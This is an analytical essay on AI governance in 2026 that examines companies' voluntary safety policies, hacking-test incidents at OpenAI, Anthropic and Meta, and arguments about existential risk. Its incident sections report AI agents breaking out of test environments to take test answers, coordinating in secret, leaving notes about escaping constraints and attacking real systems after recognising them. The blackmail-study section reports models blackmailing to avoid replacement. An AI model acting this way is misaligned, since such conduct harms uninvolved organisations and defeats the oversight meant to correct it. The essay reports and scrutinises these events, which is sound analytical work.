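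The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy still includes some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't. Neither condition applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, when a pause would matter most.

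The timing of another change looks bad. The old policy had a lower threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks of models pursuing goals of their own to acceptable levels. In an update log entry of 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, which concerns doubling the pace of progress. It had published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, though, without waiting for the model to cross the lower threshold.

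According to thezvi's detailed blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the change closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause and thought it better to admit that than to maintain a promise nobody would honour. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally.

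Their defence is persuasive about Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't support the idea that voluntary promises can control a dangerous technology, because it rests on the view that the most important promise was never likely to bind. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that does not commit it to pausing.

The new rules had their first serious trial in November. When Anthropic declared that it had reached the research threshold, the policy called for security projects, better logs and outside review, but not a halt. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the company had activated part of the policy. Later that month, Anthropic voluntarily decided to delay a training run, which Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

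The announcement may even support Anthropic's reasoning. With the threat of a pause gone, the company declared a threshold early, based on models it had not yet built, and the milder consequences may have made it more candid. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the candour may instead have come from securities law, and one case is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

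### How well companies keep their promises

The best direct measurement, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), covers an older set of promises. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also get zero. The study therefore measures openness at least as much as conduct.

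The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter control of AI, grades companies on their overall safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight and concrete safeguards. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are based in the United States, China and Europe respectively. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Safety practices evidently vary widely under self-regulation, and a public that relies on it is still exposed to the risks taken by the least careful company.

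The 2026 index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. These reversals support Türk's argument better than the grades do, since they don't depend on a scoring system. A State can also reverse its policy on military AI, but a parliament usually has to do so in public, and voters can remove the people responsible.

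Mistral objected to the grades, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add their own safety controls. It also complained of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Türk makes a similar complaint, but he wants to regulate the companies, whereas Mistral wants to spread the models more widely.

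In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late under its rule requiring them every three months. It had also left some basic techniques out of certain tests, so the models might have been more capable than the results showed. The company judged the danger minimal, which seems right for a three-day delay. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This may well have produced better tests, but it also meant that the company relaxed its own rule after missing a deadline.

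Anthropic has kept some promises early. It aimed to have an internal method by January 2027 that could break its safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026. Because Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result, the success is stronger evidence of effort than of safety.

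Voluntary outside checking of AI companies has improved, but it still has limits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, received a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and a large amount of unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR was able to publish that disagreement, which most company auditors can't do. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. That concern is sensible, but it means the public must now trust METR's word, as it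 previously had to trust Anthropic's.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company's race towards AI that can build itself, Techkoll reported. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the main charge is that the company warns about such AI while trying to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pauses. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

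The statement is good evidence that Anthropic had lost the trust of many informed people. It doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, some of which promise far less and fail the institute's own grading. A company that publishes detailed promises gives its critics more to quote, and if criticism is all it gets in return, other companies may publish less.

### What companies do better than governments

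Companies know their own systems best. They see a model months before anyone else, have records of how customers use it, and employ many of the people who know how to test it. Anthropic could find the network of fake accounts because it could see the conversations. METR's reviewers needed the company's cooperation to learn anything important. A regulator could demand such access by law, but it would still have to compete with better-paying companies for staff who understood what they were looking at.

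Rules can also lag behind the technology. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. It dropped an earlier plan to specify safeguards two levels ahead, calling it "overly rigid". If a parliament had copied the 2023 version into law, companies might now be spending money on tests that no longer measure the danger. A company that can change its own rules can weaken them, but it can also fix bad ones quickly. Requiring an outside body to approve changes could keep most of this benefit, though it would cause some delay.

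Williams and Freund write that the frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Legislators would have found it harder to require companies to publish and follow a safety framework if nobody had written one. A few companies wrote frameworks, others copied them, and governments then made parts of them compulsory. Viewed this way, voluntary rules are a stage in making law, and Türk objects to stopping at that stage.

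In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It adds that countries should harmonise their rules "to avoid a race to the bottom", the phrase Türk used about China and the United States seven months later. Williams and Freund think the company has lobbied for such rules less energetically than it should, given its own reasoning.

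## AI agents that got past their safeguards

Türk also judged that voluntary self-regulation could not stop advanced autonomous models from, in Global Issues' words, "circumventing human safeguards". In the two months before his letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

The tests measured how well the models could hack. Before releasing a model, a company sets up a practice target on a closed set of computers, turns off some of the filters used in the public version, and sees whether the model can break in. At all three companies, models reached the internet and attacked real systems.

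"Circumventing human safeguards" could describe at least three different failures:

- **A faulty test environment.** People leave a connection open by mistake, and a model uses it while doing what they told it to do.
- **A model pursuing its task past a limit.** The model meets a barrier, or finds out that its target is real, and carries on because it is still trying to finish the job.
- **A model resisting human control.** The model acts to stop people from correcting it, replacing it or switching it off.

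Engineers can close an open connection, but training a model to stop at a limit is harder because persistence also makes an agent useful. The most dangerous case would be a model that resisted control, because it would work against the people trying to fix it.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious of the disclosed incidents. OpenAI's agents tried to leave their test environment around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI (2026) identified the agents' models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype it had never planned to release. The agents were looking for the answers to their own test and took them from Hugging Face's live database.

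Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 actions by the agents. They reached internal login details, a database, some source code repositories and five customer datasets that seemed to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that tampered software had gone out to its users, but Dubach points out that the agents may still have been able to tamper with it.

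OpenAI said its models had got into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and had used two of the accounts in the attack. It had also found a few more accounts that models had got into during other tests. The technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agents had also taken control of a Modal customer's asset.

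Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the FBI. It published an account on 16 July, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). The company suspected an AI agent but did not know whose, and learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

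OpenAI misleadingly wrote in that disclosure that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which sounds as if the company caught its own mistake in time. OpenAI conceded in its August technical report that it had not known about the breach until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The July sentence may be literally true, if OpenAI's staff later found the traces themselves, but it leaves out the most worrying fact, that nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was going on.

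The incident fits the description of a model pursuing its task past a limit. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to reach the internet, rather than using a connection left open by accident, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had also reached infrastructure tied to the project that made the test, which also suggests they were still working on their assignment.

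Two details come closer to resisting human control. METR and Redwood Research, the two research organisations that OpenAI asked to analyse the events, describe agents coordinating in secret. Reuters also reported that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting free of OpenAI's constraints. An agent could do both just to finish a task, without aiming to stay switched on. But an overseer who found such notes would have trouble telling which motive was behind them, and the motive would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

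OpenAI then shut down the prototype and blocked its researchers from using it. It also tightened controls on its research computers, accepting that this would slow its work, and gave Hugging Face access to restricted AI models to help it defend itself.

### What 15 attorneys general demanded

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 US states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies for breaking consumer protection and privacy laws. Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania joined the letter, but California, where OpenAI is based, did not.

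The letter, as the office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published it, makes three demands:

- OpenAI must preserve evidence in 11 categories, including records of the break-in, of any earlier intrusions by its models and of staff concerns about test safety. The letter warns that courts could penalise the company if it fails to do so.
- OpenAI must not punish employees who lawfully report wrongdoing.
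- OpenAI must stop the kind of hacking test that led to the break-in until it shows that it can run such tests safely.

The attorneys general alleged that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, relying on press reports and company statements. Some of that material is damaging, including earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected and accounts from people familiar with OpenAI's practices that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data.

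Bird went further in the Iowa Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), saying that "the AI weaponized itself" and that OpenAI had played down the breach. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" from the start, but she was right that it had been vague, particularly about when it noticed the breach.

The demand to stop testing conflicts with Türk's request six weeks later that governments verify what agents can do, because hacking tests are one of the main ways to find out. If OpenAI stopped these tests for long, it would avoid another escape during a test but know less about the models it was about to sell.

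### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July, it tried to notify the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the earliest incident to April.

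All three incidents began with a faulty test environment. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, they did. The models were therefore attacking real systems while their instructions said that everything was simulated. Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently:

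- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it worked out that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model then used to get into more of its systems.
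- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

According to the statement, Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the calendar showed 2026, and never reconsidered.

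Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to a failure of test set-up and operations than of the models. This is fair for the research model and at least partly fair for Mythos 5, which was mistaken about the facts. It is too generous to Opus 4.7, which continued its task past a limit after learning of it. Anthropic says the models that recognised a real system and kept going had assumed it was part of the exercise, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs and does not explain the other two.

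Some press accounts overstate what Anthropic's models did. Gizmodo described Claude as "escaping testing sandboxes", and UN News wrote that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape in any of the runs.

Anthropic also suggests that newer models may behave better, since only the newest of the three stopped on its own, but it warns that three accidents are not a controlled comparison. The company arranged talks with METR about an independent review and promised to monitor its tests, and the contractors who run them, more closely.

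Meta then disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had attacked an unnamed outside organisation during another test run by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems. Meta blamed Irregular for leaving the connection open. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters it was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed and not an escape.

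It is unclear who first noticed the Meta incident. Anthropic had alerted Irregular to the fault nine days earlier, and the checks that followed may have revealed the incident. On the evidence so far, it belongs with the faulty test environments, but that could change if Meta's records show that the model had identified its target as real. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta, dated 7 August, questioning how the company contains its models, monitors them and authorises tests with weaker safeguards.

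### The blackmail study

None of these incidents clearly shows a model resisting human control. Türk's other example on 7 September, AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, would show that. The Next Web notes that he did not connect it to a named system. According to Gizmodo, he probably meant a study Anthropic published in 2025, which tested 16 models.

Anthropic's researchers placed models from several developers in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email read that an executive planned to replace it. It also learned an embarrassing secret about the executive. Many of the models threatened to reveal the secret in at least some runs, although nobody had told them to.

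The study shows that a model can choose to harm someone to avoid being replaced, and models from more than one company did so. It cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote scenarios that put the secret in front of the model and left it few other ways to achieve its goal. An AI office assistant is rarely in that position, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. Still, a high rate of blackmail in the experiment is a reason to be careful about giving agents private information and little supervision.

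Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never blackmail anyone in these scenarios, but a model might behave well because it recognises a test. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and can tell when they are being tested. Mythos 5, by contrast, did real damage because it mistook the real world for a test. Both problems make it harder to predict from test results how a model will behave in real use.

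### Tests, outsiders and optional disclosure

The companies can reasonably reply that these were tests and that they disclosed the results themselves. Discovering in a test that a model can break into a real business is better than discovering it after millions of people have the model. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. It also searched its records although no victim had complained, and published details that made its models look bad. If companies expect only punishment for finding and disclosing such incidents, they may search less thoroughly.

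But Hugging Face, the security company and the business whose data Opus 4.7 reached had not agreed to take part in a test. They suffered the consequences of the developers' mistakes. Anthropic's victims could not defend themselves because they did not know anything had happened.

The disclosures were also less voluntary than they look. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI and the public before OpenAI said anything. The technology news site The Information published its story about Meta before the company released a statement, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. Only Anthropic came forward before a victim or a journalist did, but evidence of its earliest incident had been in its records since April.

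Although some incident-reporting laws exist, the companies still had a lot of control over what the public learned. OpenAI, for example, limited METR and Redwood's review to the events of 7 to 13 July, so their 91-page analysis could not cover the earlier warning signs that the attorneys general had asked about, or how OpenAI responded once it knew.

Türk was right that voluntary precautions had failed to contain advanced agents, and this had happened at three leading companies. The incidents are weaker evidence that his remedies would have worked. A duty to report serious incidents would not have helped during the week when OpenAI did not know about its incident, but a duty to monitor such tests as they ran might have. Outside testing, his most detailed request, also carries a risk, because the faulty environment at both Anthropic and Meta belonged to an outside tester, Irregular. Irregular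 was working for the developers, so it was not the independent body Türk had in mind. But an independent body would handle the same models with their filters off, so its computers would have to be at least as secure as the developers'.

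## Existential risk and irreversible change

Türk used the term "existential risk" much more loosely than philosophers do when he wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". Nick Bostrom, who brought the term into wide use, defines it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as a risk that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanent and drastic damage to its potential for a good future. Toby Ord defines it more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

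A catastrophe can count as existential under these definitions even if some people survive. Ord includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a worldwide tyranny that never ends. But the damage has to be permanent and affect humanity as a whole. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors rebuilt.

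A risk to "every aspect of our lives" need not meet either condition. AI could ruin privacy or a whole profession and still leave humanity most of its prospects. People often use "existential" for such losses, as when they call the internet an existential threat to local newspapers, and a human rights official has good reason to care about losses far short of extinction. But Türk was writing to companies whose staff use the word in the strict sense, in a week when the news was full of warnings about human extinction. Many readers probably thought he was claiming more than his examples support.

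### Four kinds of damage

A change is irreversible if no later effort can restore what people had before, regardless of how bad the change is. A month-long national blackout would be terrible, and the deaths it caused would be permanent, but engineers could restore the power. The leak of one person's medical records is irreversible even though it affects only that person.

Türk's warnings make more sense once they are sorted into four classes:

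- **Extinction.** Nobody survives, so nobody can recover.
- **Permanent loss of human control.** People survive, but AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can correct them or switch them off. This is existential in the strict sense if it destroys humanity's chance of a good future.
- **Collapse of vital services.** Power, hospitals, communications or government stop working. Many people could die, but countries normally recover.
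- **Irreversible but survivable change.** Life goes on without something that people can't get back, such as their privacy or their power over the companies that govern much of their lives.

The table puts each example from the reported letter into one class.

| Example in the letter | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous models get around human safeguards | Permanent loss of human control | Only in the extreme case; OpenAI could still shut down its prototype in July |
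| Agent failures paralyse services, communications and infrastructure | Collapse of vital services | Engineers can usually restore them |
| Agent failures strike at democratic institutions | Collapse of vital services | A country can repeat an election |
| Essential services move to AI platforms and shut out people at the margins | Collapse of vital services, for those people | A government can reopen the counter |
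| Large datasets and surveillance erode privacy | Irreversible but survivable change | Nobody can recall every copy of the data |
| AI disinformation distorts public debate | Irreversible but survivable change | Lost trust may return, but slowly |
| Automation deepens inequality | Irreversible but survivable change | Taxes could reduce it, unless the owners of AI can block them |
| The world relies on a few companies' decisions | Irreversible but survivable change | Parliaments can still regulate them, but this may get harder |

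None of these examples describes a route to extinction. In the closest passage, which Global Issues paraphrases, Türk says that AI safety involves more than making sure AI doesn't destroy humanity. He seems to take that danger as given.

The problem in the last row could become more serious if a few companies or governments gained permanent power over everyone else, which would be the endless tyranny that Ord describes. But Türk's complaint was about the present, when a parliament can still pass a law.

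### An argument in five steps

Türk called for action "before it is too late" in his speech of 7 September. The reasoning behind that phrase is common in debates about AI, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. Safeguards lag behind.
3. Competition discourages companies from being careful.
4. Some failures cannot be undone.
5. Governments must therefore act before they have proof of the danger.

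The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, gives a scientific assessment of most of these points. It represents a broad consensus among the panel's 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, though no member has to agree with every point. It does not cover military AI, which is outside the panel's mandate.

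A second assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February. It brought together over 100 experts, and 29 countries nominated advisers. Yoshua Bengio led the report and also co-chairs the UN panel, which cites it several times, so neither assessment is fully independent confirmation of the other.

#### Capabilities

The first premise is the easiest to defend. The panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. By November, Anthropic was reporting 74 per cent for a model that could use tools. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.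 In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

High scores can be misleading, because models may have memorised answers during training, and the panel warns of this as well as of models' continuing struggle to carry out complex projects reliably. METR's measure also counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, which would not be good enough for an agent running a power grid. These problems make it less clear what a particular score means in practice, but they give little reason to doubt the trend.

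#### Safeguards

The panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents won't violate their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers also got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents and code that the agents read.

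The lack of a guarantee would not mean much by itself, since nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash either. But decades of accident records and independent inspectors let passengers know roughly how small that risk is. The panel points out that AI has no comparable system of outside assessment.

It is less clear how dangerous this gap already is. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not yet capable of escaping everyone's control with no clear way to regain it, although they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), a summary by the German AI research centre DFKI, also highlights agents' growing autonomy. In OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face five months later, agents got past a barrier and did damage, but people stopped them once they noticed.

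#### Competition

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that researchers who see the danger continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they don't. Even if each of them is right about the competitor, their decisions to continue produce the race they fear.

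Competition puts pressure on AI companies to be less cautious, but they can sometimes resist it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave up some sales by offering a preview of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organisations. The United Nations panel sees this as part of a pattern of developers restricting models that exceed their own risk thresholds.

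#### Failures that cannot be undone

On the fourth premise, the panel says only that mistakes "are not always reversible". Its clearest example is the release of a powerful open-weight model, whose trained files anyone can download. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them or stop people from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can still withdraw it.

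Other kinds of damage are easier to repair. Democratic institutions can sometimes undo an election result they no longer trust. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference, which allowed the country to vote again, though people still dispute how much the interference mattered.

Extinction is irreversible, but that is not evidence of how likely it is. The panel writes that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability of human extinction from AI. Bengio separated what scientists know about AI risks from what can only be "plausibly extrapolated", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (22 September). Rising capabilities and weak safeguards belong to the first category, and extinction belongs to the second.

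#### Acting before proof

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", a phrase it takes from the International AI Safety Report. Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but it may arrive too late for them to act on it. António Guterres said in a United Nations press release (2026) that "the cost of waiting is rising".

Even if the first four steps are true, a government should act only if the particular action would reduce the danger enough to justify its downsides, a condition the five steps omit. The panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument already in use and says their effectiveness is rarely measured. So the danger is better supported by evidence than the effectiveness of most remedies.

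### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Coxon had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. When he resigned, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in public to sound sensible but expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His post got more than 150 million views in about two days.

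Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI will kill all humans, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the ..." (Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals its makers intend) and was not clearly on track to have one.

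NDTV also quotes him as saying in the same reply, "I think the risk from present models is low." He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn do the same. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. His figure is therefore a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, not an estimate of the risk from today's Claude.

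Such warnings may be advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from their alarming statements, and pointed to the coming stock market listings and the US midterm elections. The question is reasonable to ask about chief executives, but self-interest is a much weaker explanation for Coxon's warning. He told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Anthropic went public ten weeks later, so he probably gave up a lot of money.

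Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, and Hubinger's reply is good evidence that Coxon described some of his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but neither shows that those beliefs are true. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with AI safety and presumably attracts people who already think AI is very dangerous, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than agreement among randomly chosen computer scientists.

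They are not isolated cases, though. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety resignations or mass statements from frontier companies since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Some signatories may not believe that extinction is likely, but the letter shows that the worry extends well beyond one company's safety team.

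### What a 10 per cent chance means

Suppose the risk were 10 per cent over a decade, with the same risk each year. If *p* is the yearly risk, humanity's chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 per cent. This is slightly more than 1 per cent because humanity faces each year's risk only if it has survived the years before. At exactly 1 per cent a year, the ten-year risk would be about 9.6 per cent.

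But Hubinger thinks that present models pose little danger and that the danger would come with superintelligence, so he doesn't seem to believe the risk is constant. If there were no risk for the first five years, it would have to be about 2.1 per cent a year for the remaining five to produce the same total. He also said "greater than" 10 per cent, so these figures are minimums.

Calculations like these can make the number look more scientific than it is. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but we have no record of other civilisations that built superintelligence and whether they survived. Weather forecasters can check how often it rained when they gave a 10 per cent chance. Hubinger's forecast can't be checked this way because it concerns a single event, and nobody would be alive to check it if the worst happened. His figure is an informed judgment based on his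 knowledge of the technology and his assumptions about its future.

Informed people also disagree widely about the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over a century at about one in ten. The lower estimates are also open to doubt, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The United Nations panel notes, for example, that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had expected.

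A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, which would justify a lot of precautions. Some people conclude that the exact probability hardly matters, but this argument is sound only if there is an independent reason to take the probability seriously. Otherwise, the same arithmetic would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imagined disaster, however unlikely, if its supposed death toll were large enough. For AI there are independent reasons, including the failures of control that researchers have already seen, but they don't establish whether the probability is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

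### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most thorough alternative to this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and that people should not think of it as a new species that might take over.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from changes in how people and organisations work, which are slower still. A model may quickly become able to pass a medical exam, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and redesign its routines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these changes to take decades, which would leave time to notice problems and correct them.

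Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very clever system can do only what its connections and permissions allow, so people can reduce the danger by restricting them. Engineers already limit the danger from other complicated systems with audits, fail-safes and strict limits on access. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company would hand important decisions to an AI that had not proved reliable in less important ones, since failures would cost the company money.

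The evidence on adoption partly supports them. The panel cites Danish studies that found almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages. It also notes that factories had electricity for decades before they became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign them.

The incidents of July 2026 are harder to fit into their account. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents or given them any permissions, and the agents took what they needed. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't protect anyone from a system that can break in, and it doesn't slow down the AI companies. According to the panel, AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. If self-improvement happens, it will start in the organisations that adopt AI fastest.

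Still, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the incident supports their advice. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning a society that can absorb failures whoever causes them, and Hugging Face did detect the intruder and remove it. They also warn that trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors would concentrate power and leave everyone else dependent on them, a fear Türk shares. He and they disagree mainly about whether society will always be able to recover. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system could be irreversible, resilience is not enough, but nobody has shown that such a system is coming soon or that it would fail this way.

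In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the same two writers objected to numbers like Hubinger's, arguing that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates that nobody can justify to those who disagree. This argument is strong against a law that cites 10 per cent as a fact, but weaker against Türk, who gave no probability.

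### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some rights advocates think people talk too much about extinction. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, criticised an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the real harms came from what people and companies were already doing with automated systems, including exploiting workers and concentrating power. They argued that stories about all-powerful future machines hide the responsibility of those people and companies.

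The objection is partly about blame. If the danger is a machine with a will of its own, the company that built it can appear as a worried bystander, or even as the expert who should advise the government. Harm from a landlord's use of a biased screening tool, by contrast, can be traced to someone who can be sued.

Members of the UN panel have made a related complaint. At an event in New York on 21 September, Joëlle Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, has an interest in a calmer public. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel, has no such interest, but she complained that people had long talked as if AI risk were either existential, with killer robots on the way, or did not really matter. She wanted people to talk about everything in between as well. She still took the existential danger seriously,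 and had said in July, when the panel's report came out, that the risks to "our species" were too high.

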